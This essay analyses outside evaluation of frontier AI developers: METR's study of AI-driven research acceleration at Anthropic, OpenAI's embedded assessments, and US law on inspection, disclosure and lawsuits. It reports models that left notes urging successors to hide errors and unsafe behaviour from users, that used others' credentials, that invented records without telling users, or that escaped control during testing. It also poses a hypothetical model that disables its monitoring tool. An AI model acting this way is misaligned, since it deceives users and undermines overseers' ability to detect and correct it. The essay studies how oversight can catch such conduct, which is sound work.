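The first assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was light, relying entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

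The other two assessments, published on 5 November, relied on much deeper access. For about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators. Even so, it is the best evidence so far of what METR can learn at Anthropic.

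METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR judged overall that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's full range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks.

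Part of the evidence came from three internal models stronger than any on sale. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who could test only public models would have underestimated the change.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and thought that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough could not explain why the acceleration had lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

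The employees' own estimates are weaker evidence. In informal polls and interviews, those using the strongest internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Overall progress had only doubled, so either they overestimated the effect or other parts of the work slowed them down. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but saw signs that this might change soon.

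These figures bear on a safety threshold that Anthropic set for itself, the point at which AI lets it make two years' progress in one. By then, it plans to have better protection against theft of its models and to be closely monitoring its internal AI development. In August, it told the public that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that report.

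METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it said the public report understated the acceleration overall. People who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect how close Anthropic's private estimate was to that threshold.

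The public could not check most of METR's reasoning either. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help rivals go faster and so increase the danger.

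His argument is a good reason to keep training methods out of a public report, but not to keep them from a government reviewer or a second evaluator who could check METR's conclusions in confidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in these assessments. The October agreement limits redactions to defined categories, and the three the press reported do not obviously cover everything that makes research faster. If the embedded team repeats the study, Anthropic will have to publish more of the evidence, interpret "architecture" broadly, or rely on a category the press did not report.

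## OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising that OpenAI would embed outside evaluators too. The evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, on narrower terms than Altman had described.

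### The promise, the Accord and the dismissals

Between those dates, on 29 September, OpenAI made a second, weaker commitment by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Accord includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because the Accord is voluntary and doesn't specify what access the auditor gets, a company could plausibly satisfy it by hiring a firm to review its safety documents, without letting any auditor work inside the company.

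OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting the Accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the agreements plausibly meet that commitment. But he points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise, and he suspects the company is backing away from it.

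In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the evaluators. CNBC reported that two of the three blamed their dismissals on their contact with outside evaluators, while OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information. The public evidence does not settle which account is right. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as a warning about self-policing, though he helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral in the dispute.

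Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that, in his last week, outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

A company must be able to discipline people who give away its secrets, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for doing so. But evaluators learn a great deal from what employees volunteer, and employees who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong will probably volunteer less.

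### What each organisation will study

| Assessor | Subject | Main access | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models undermine their own or their successors' controls | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, reward records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | A report on released models only |
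| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | Samples of checkpoints, of the model's attempts at tasks and of monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Some of what it learns, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

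Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will test the four claims about subversion that Apollo proposed in its earlier paper. One report will cover the claim about training, and a second will cover those about tests, internal use and detection.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites an earlier disclosure by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will be able to read the model's reasoning, where available, alongside the rewards it received. If attempts with such notes scored higher on average than similar attempts without them, training may have encouraged the notes.

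Six people working for four months provide 24 person-months, or six for each of the four claims if they divide the time evenly. OpenAI also limits Apollo to agreed models and periods. This limit matters most for the claim about internal use, because Apollo can only say that it found no subversion in the models and months it examined.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's tests instead of relying on them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests for known failures, such as getting around restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, or carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being judged respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. It had expected models to behave better when they knew they were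 being tested.

Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests help to rank models. The tests may be much worse at predicting how often a given model will misbehave, and they can miss whole kinds of failure. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for these failures, and the agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI then writes new fixed tests to cover them. Transluce can run its own tools and tests on the models it receives, so it can look for failures that OpenAI's methods missed.

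OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, including a study of how test results affect decisions to release a model. The study matters because even an excellent test does little good if the company ignores a bad score.

METR will be free to choose what to investigate, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed something wider, "a broad survey of misalignment". METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The largest run is a sensible place to start because it is likely to feed into the company's most capable models, but finding no problems there would reveal little about smaller research models. METR's other assessment would examine whether OpenAI's monitoring catches bad behaviour. In November the two organisations had not yet agreed on its scope.

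Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. thezvi compares this to contract work, and mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate. But a firm that helps to fix a training run is badly placed to judge whether the run went well.

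### The rules they share

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a protocol covering scope, workspace, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors' announcements give more detail.

Each assessment begins with an agreed scope. Assessors can ask for more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers could then see a pattern of refusals without seeing the withheld material.

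The work takes place in a secure environment on site. OpenAI supplies Transluce's computers, computing power and desks, but Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable, though a company could misuse it to keep out a known critic. The protocol also requires disclosure of conflicts and sets cool-off periods, which usually means that someone must wait before taking a job where confidential knowledge would be valuable.

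Transluce can appeal decisions about access or redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a group on the board of the OpenAI Foundation that Transluce describes as independent. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, much as Brundage and colleagues recommend for boards. This is one of the better features of the agreement, because at least one body with authority over the company will see evidence that the public doesn't.

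OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request the removal of confidential material. The protocol also provides for "responsible disclosure periods", which in computer security are the time a company gets to fix a weakness before anyone describes it in public.

The strictest rules cover Apollo's contact with OpenAI employees. OpenAI selects the people Apollo may interview, and Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo must send any follow-up on confidential matters through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

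### When an employee reports something damaging

Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that a model learned during training to switch off a monitoring tool, that doing so raised its score, and that managers noticed but let the run continue. The engineer's account would contradict the claim that training did not encourage subversion, but Apollo would not yet be allowed to publish that account.

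Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI agreed, Apollo could publish it with any confidential details removed. If OpenAI declined, the result would depend on what else Apollo could see:

- If the run is within the agreed scope, Apollo can read the reward records. Should they show that attempts which disabled the tool scored higher, Apollo can publish this as its own finding. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.
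- If the run is outside the scope, or OpenAI withholds the records, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said. It can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

If OpenAI declined to give Apollo access to the run, readers would learn that Apollo could not confirm the claim about training, but not that an engineer had contradicted it. They also couldn't tell whether OpenAI declined because the engineer was wrong, the subject was secret, or the truth was embarrassing. But OpenAI could no longer present the report as clearing its training, and repeated refusals on the same subject would look worse.

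Even with good access to the run, Apollo might be able to prove only half of the engineer's account. Reward records can show what training encouraged, but evidence of whether managers knew about it and chose to continue may exist only in internal messages and people's memories.

OpenAI has a fair reason to want some check on what employees say. An engineer may misremember or repeat a rumour, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for the facts. But Apollo could guard against mistakes just as well by publishing the account as unconfirmed, next to OpenAI's response. The attestation rule also lets the company keep an accurate account out of the report.

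Requesting an attestation might also expose the source. If Apollo has interviewed ten people and only two of them worked on the run, OpenAI could guess who spoke. After the October dismissals, an engineer might not take that risk. Apollo could reduce the risk by searching the records first and requesting an attestation only if the search failed.

An engineer who was not on the list would face a bigger obstacle. OpenAI said in a statement to NPR (carried by Boise State Public Radio) that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. This helps when Apollo wants to interview a particular specialist, but not when an employee will talk only if the company doesn't find out.

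### Whether OpenAI can veto a finding

OpenAI has the final say over the choice of models, records and interviewees, and it can use those choices to influence what an assessor finds. Some coverage implies that OpenAI controls the results. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to the company having "final say on much of what is being investigated", which is accurate for those choices. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

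The terms that Apollo and Transluce have published do not give OpenAI a general veto over either organisation's conclusions. Apollo can publish independent conclusions and explain how any redactions affect them, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report.

Two of the rules do work as vetoes over particular kinds of information: the attestation rule, when Apollo has no other evidence, and the rule that forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If OpenAI's tests rated it as honest but Transluce caught it deceiving people, Transluce could tell the company and the Safety and Security Committee, but not the public. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally, so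 the rule hides results about the kind of model the public has most reason to ask about.

OpenAI also has broad power over what evidence Transluce can publish. It can ask Transluce to redact "intellectual property and other non-public information", which could describe almost everything an embedded evaluator sees. Anthropic's October agreement with METR limits redactions to narrowly defined categories. Transluce says it can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which protects readers from being misled but doesn't let them check the reasoning.

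### How far the terms are from employee-like access

Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee, and calls the pilot an ambitious first step. Apollo Research argued on 29 September that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access", but accepted less access seven weeks later. It stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

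Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. The second point fits OpenAI's descriptions of the Apollo and Transluce assessments, which promise conversations with researchers who can provide context. She also objected that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging service OpenAI's staff use.

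The lack of access to Slack matters because messages show how people reacted to a problem before they knew an outsider would ask about it. OpenAI missed several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and an evaluator reading the relevant channels might have seen that nobody responded to them. OpenAI has reasons not to open every channel, since staff also discuss personal and legal matters on Slack, but it could let METR search the channels about the training run METR is studying.

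OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving access to some of the most sensitive models and tools its researchers use. The access is indeed deep in some respects, because it includes raw reasoning, unreleased checkpoints and reward records, which is far more than outside testers usually get.

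The assessors' access is narrow, though, and much of the value of being an employee comes from having broad access. An employee who finds something odd in one project can ask a colleague about another, while an assessor at OpenAI may need new permission to do the same. The Hugging Face investigators got most of their evidence only because OpenAI let them come back and ask for more.

The lack of standards is a weaker defence. No law or agreed code defines embedded access, but Altman himself chose the phrase "employee-like access", and Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a developer could give METR roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have. Korbak concluded that Altman's statement was "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to withdraw quietly. His firing gives him a motive to think badly of the company, but the published terms support him on the difference in access.

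thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the question the FRONTIER Act's annual audits would put to every large developer. Transluce's planned study of release decisions would come closest, but its details are not final. Nathan Calvin, another critic, thinks METR's scope extremely narrow but considers the collaborations reasonable as a first step towards broader ones.

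OpenAI will soon be able to show whether it meant what it said about deeper access. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January 2027, and Apollo's can't finish before mid-March even if it began on the day of the announcement. The follow-up with Transluce will need new terms, and METR's monitoring assessment still needs a scope. In both negotiations, OpenAI could allow results about internal models, unapproved contacts or searches of internal messages without waiting for an outside standard.

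## Legal limits on licences, inspections and disclosure

OpenAI can refuse an assessor's request because only a contract governs the assessor's access. A law could make access mandatory, but the US Constitution limits what a law can require. No American court has ruled on a licence to train a model, so the nearest precedents concern encryption software, junkyards, hotels and pesticides.

### Speech

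A prior restraint stops people from speaking until an official allows it, and American courts presume it is unconstitutional. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and federal export rules required him to get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges found the rules an unlawful prior restraint. They reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government then relaxed the rules and the rehearing never took place, so the decision has little formal weight.

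Later courts agreed that code is speech but let the government regulate what the code does. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The order targeted the program's function, so it only had to serve a substantial government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

A developer could argue that a model is closer to a publication than to a tool for copying DVDs, because people choose its training text and shape the views it expresses. Refusing a licence would then suppress that expression before anyone had broken a law. The government would answer that people don't read a model's parameters to learn what its developer thinks, and that the licence depends on whether the model can help build a weapon. This answer is more convincing for training, which consists of running chips, than for publishing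 weights, which researchers study and discuss. A ban on research into more efficient training, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would be the hardest to defend if it stopped researchers from publishing their findings.

Procedural safeguards can reduce the risk. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act within a short time limit and justify any ban, and that a judge must rule promptly. S. 5616 would have allowed 95 days for a decision and sent appeals to the Secretary of Commerce instead of a judge. The FRONTIER Act does better because it would let a developer bring a constitutional claim while a provisional order is in force. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court accepted a permit scheme without the *Freedman* safeguards because permits did not depend on what speakers wanted to say and the scheme set clear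 grounds for refusal.

The First Amendment also limits what the government can make a company say. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. AI developers might raise the same objection if they were required to publish their opinions about catastrophic risk. A requirement to publish test results and incident counts would be easier to defend in court, since courts give the government more room to compel companies to disclose plain facts about a product.

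### Searches

Inspectors normally need a warrant to enter business premises against the owner's wishes. The Supreme Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld surprise inspections of junkyards because the state had a substantial interest in curbing the trade in stolen car parts, surprise was necessary, and the statute limited when, where and what officers could search.

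*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) read this exception narrowly. A city rule let police demand hotel guest registers on the spot, and five of the nine justices struck it down because a hotel owner who refused could be arrested before any neutral official had reviewed the demand. They counted only four industries that the Court had treated as closely regulated: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running junkyards.

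AI has no comparable history of regulation, which favours the developers. But the *Patel* majority also reasoned that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to the public, and the government could argue that frontier models do. A licensing law would help make the industry closely regulated, though a court might object to Congress creating its own exception.

The government could also avoid the argument by getting warrants. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a judge can approve an inspection because it follows a neutral plan, without evidence of wrongdoing or advance notice to the company. A bill that gives inspectors complete access, as H.R. 10538 reportedly does, would be much safer from legal challenge if it required warrants. *Patel* allows police to guard a hotel register while the owner challenges a demand to see it. An AI law could likewise order a developer to preserve its logs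 and checkpoints until a judge rules.

An evaluator whom a company invites in needs no warrant, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only governments. But a private assessor who enters under a legal mandate may count as a government agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

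### Trade secrets and public records

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides in return for permission to sell the products. The Supreme Court found that publishing data submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because the law then promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted later, because it accepted that exchange knowing the agency could disclose the data.

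On that reasoning, an AI law could announce in advance what the agency would publish. Later cases make this less certain. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. A developer could argue the same about selling a chatbot. But the Court remarked that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous, and the government would compare frontier models to pesticides.

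Showing a secret to inspectors who keep it confidential is much less risky than publishing it, because its value depends on rivals not knowing it. Inspectors could read training code on the company's premises and publish only their conclusions. *Certified Safe* also recommends strong information and personnel security at the agency, to protect competition and the regulator's access.

Once a federal agency holds a file, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts confidential business information. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made that exemption easier to use by applying it to information that a company normally keeps private, at least if the government has promised to keep it private too. A criminal law also punishes officials who leak trade secrets.

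These rules should reassure developers, but an exemption this broad can also keep evidence of danger from the public. Congress could require the agency to disclose test scores, incidents and the reasons for its decisions, while explicitly exempting weights and training code. The public has even less access to private evaluators' files. Under *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), people generally can't request a private organisation's records until an agency obtains them, even if the government funded the work.

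### Thresholds and private judgements

Congress can't give away its power to make laws, but it can let an agency fill in the details if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle". Six of the nine justices applied this rule generously in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), upholding a programme in which an agency sets the charges that fund telephone and internet services. By then the Court had gone 90 years without striking down a statute for giving an agency too much power.

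An agency could probably adjust a compute threshold if Congress stated the purpose and the factors to consider. Opponents would say that the threshold determines who may develop a major technology, and that elected lawmakers should make that choice. This objection is stronger against H.R. 10538, which reportedly lets the secretary define "advanced" AI, than against the FRONTIER Act, which lets an official raise a fixed threshold but not lower it. Officials would also struggle to base a licensing scheme on an old, general statute, because *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance.

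Giving power to private bodies is harder to justify. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court allowed coal producers to propose prices because a public commission supervised them and made the decisions.

The FRONTIER Act fits the second case better. Its licensed assessors report and recommend, but only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model. Anthropic's framework would be more open to legal challenge if lawmakers adopted the option that stops the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, since the government's power to act could then depend on a private evaluator's finding. Supporters could argue that an official would still choose whether to go to court. They would have a better defence if the agency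 could reject or repeat an evaluator's work.

### Agreements between rivals

Amodei wants developers to coordinate the pace of progress, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider the defence, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts would reject a safety defence of a pact to train models more slowly for the same reason. Such a pact would also resemble the one alleged in a 1969 case, which American carmakers settled after the Justice Department accused them of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment.

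Developers could reply that a temporary pause to fix test environments improves the product, and that they still compete on everything else. A court might accept this argument for a short, specific safety measure, but probably not for a general limit on how capable models may become.

An agreement to use common evaluators is much easier to defend, because each company could still build and sell what it liked. The danger is that the companies could set the standard in a way that excludes competitors. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote against a plastic alternative, and the Supreme Court let their competitor's claim stand. Five rich developers could similarly write a test that only they can afford to pass. An independent body should choose the standards and the evaluators, and the evaluators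 should keep each company's plans from the others.

Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an agreement under antitrust law, but its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord wouldn't protect an agreement to limit the pace of AI development either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval by officials did not excuse oil companies that had fixed prices. A statute could exempt such an agreement from antitrust law or impose the same limit on every developer, and developers can legally lobby for such a law together.

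### Employees who speak to evaluators

Employees at AI companies usually sign confidentiality agreements, and whistleblower laws override those agreements only for disclosures to certain people. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

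Neither law lists private evaluators. An engineer whom the company authorises to speak to an evaluator is safe within that authorisation but has little protection for volunteering anything else. The October dismissals at OpenAI show why this gap matters, whichever side's account is correct. The engineer could instead go to the attorney general, whose office has invited anyone with relevant information about OpenAI to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But the engineer may have only a doubt to raise, not an accusation, and an evaluator could check it quietly.

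Companies can fairly object that a right to tell any outsider would let staff pass secrets to rivals. A narrower law could protect disclosures to licensed or formally appointed evaluators who are bound by confidentiality, and void contracts that forbid such disclosures. It should also protect staff who make honest mistakes, since few engineers see enough of a project to be certain.

### When an evaluator is wrong

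An evaluator that carelessly clears a dangerous model may have to compensate its client, but its duty to everyone else is less clear. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender sued accountants who had certified a false balance sheet. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim because it feared exposing accountants to unlimited claims from people they had never dealt with. The accountants could still be liable for fraud.

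Courts are more willing to help people who suffer physical harm. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal, and a California court let her sue the magazine's publisher for endorsing them carelessly. An AI evaluator that invites the public to rely on its approval takes a similar risk. A report that states what the evaluator tested and what it could not see is safer and more accurate.

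Liability encourages careful work, but it could drive small evaluators out of the market without compensating many victims. One of the FRONTIER Act's tests for catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage, and METR's $71 million in funding commitments would cover about 7% of that. The Act would shield evaluators from much of this liability. Capping damages for ordinary negligence and requiring insurance up to the cap would still give evaluators some financial reason to be careful. Insurers would have to price the risk, which is difficult for disasters that have never happened.

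### Legal privilege

Companies can also keep a risk document away from outsiders by involving lawyers. *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) protects what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a lawyer that an agent escaped its test environment, investigators can't demand to know what was said in that conversation, but they can still ask the engineer what the agent did.

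Hiring a lawyer does not make every document privileged. After a data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from a security firm. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over in 2020, finding that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. Courts would probably treat an AI developer's routine safety assessments the same way.

Waiver is the harder problem, because a company that shows a privileged document to an evaluator may have to show it to everyone who sues. Most federal appeals courts apply this rule even to documents a company gives the government voluntarily, so a cautious lawyer will tell the company to withhold them. Plaintiffs have a good reason to oppose any change, since those documents may prove that the company knew of a danger. Congress already lets banks give privileged material to their supervisors without losing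 the privilege against others. An AI law could protect material given to appointed evaluators in the same way, while requiring companies to disclose the facts of every incident in a separate document.

### The FTC inquiry

Without a licensing law, a developer can train almost any model and answer for the consequences later. Governments then have to rely on general laws to act against companies that mislead or endanger people.

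The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent formal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath and send demands to other companies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

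These demands go further than the access agreements in one respect, because a company can't decline them just because the subject is outside an agreed scope. It can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, and the FTC needs a court order to enforce one. But the inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices, so the agency has to connect a model's behaviour to that standard. Deception is easier to prove than unfairness if a company advertised safeguards it didn't have. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. An attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit this test well, and a secret training run that has not yet hurt anyone barely fits it.

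ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. But for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, the agency usually gets an order governing the company's future conduct, and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. Such orders often require regular outside assessments, so the FTC could impose a form of auditing without a new law. These assessments may be unreliable, however. Facebook's outside assessor, PwC, reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated its FTC order.

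### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider demand for information at the start of October. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI's foundation and operating company in San Francisco Superior Court. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable harm to a community.

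According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers had found. The state's investigators thus learned something that months of voluntary disclosure had not revealed.

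They learned little else. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get documents, because a judge can settle disputes over them and punish a party that disobeys.

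If California wins, the court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, return money and give up profits. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the penalty at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Eighty violations by each of two defendants would total $400,000. If the court counted one violation for each of a million people misled about safety, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. California judges have wide discretion over how to count violations, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the state can prove that OpenAI deceived the public.

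The nuisance claim is less predictable. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court made paint companies pay to remove lead paint they had promoted while knowing its dangers. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend public nuisance law to the marketing of opioids because it thought lawmakers should decide such policy. OpenAI could argue that the same is true of AI. California can answer that it objects to particular unsafe experiments, and that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems.

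Other plaintiffs want something closer to a licence. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that this request was still pending in November. Eight more states sued in October, partly to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A court would struggle to enforce that condition. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order to maintain reasonable data security because it was too vague to obey.

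In November several nonprofits asked a California court to stop five developers from creating or deploying new models. The nonprofits must show that they lost money or property, and they claim to have diverted resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a claim of that kind in 2023. But an order this broad would have a judge do what Congress has declined to do, and the developers would surely also raise the free-speech objections.

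### What an access contract can enforce

| Instrument | What it can obtain | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| FTC demand | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony | The FTC asks a federal court to order compliance |
| California subpoena | Documents and answers relevant to the state's investigation | The state asks a court to order compliance |
| California lawsuit | Evidence during the case; changes in practice, repayment and penalties if the state wins | The judge can impose sanctions |
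| Access contract | The access and publication rights both sides agreed | The evaluator can publish the refusal, if its terms allow, or sue for breach |

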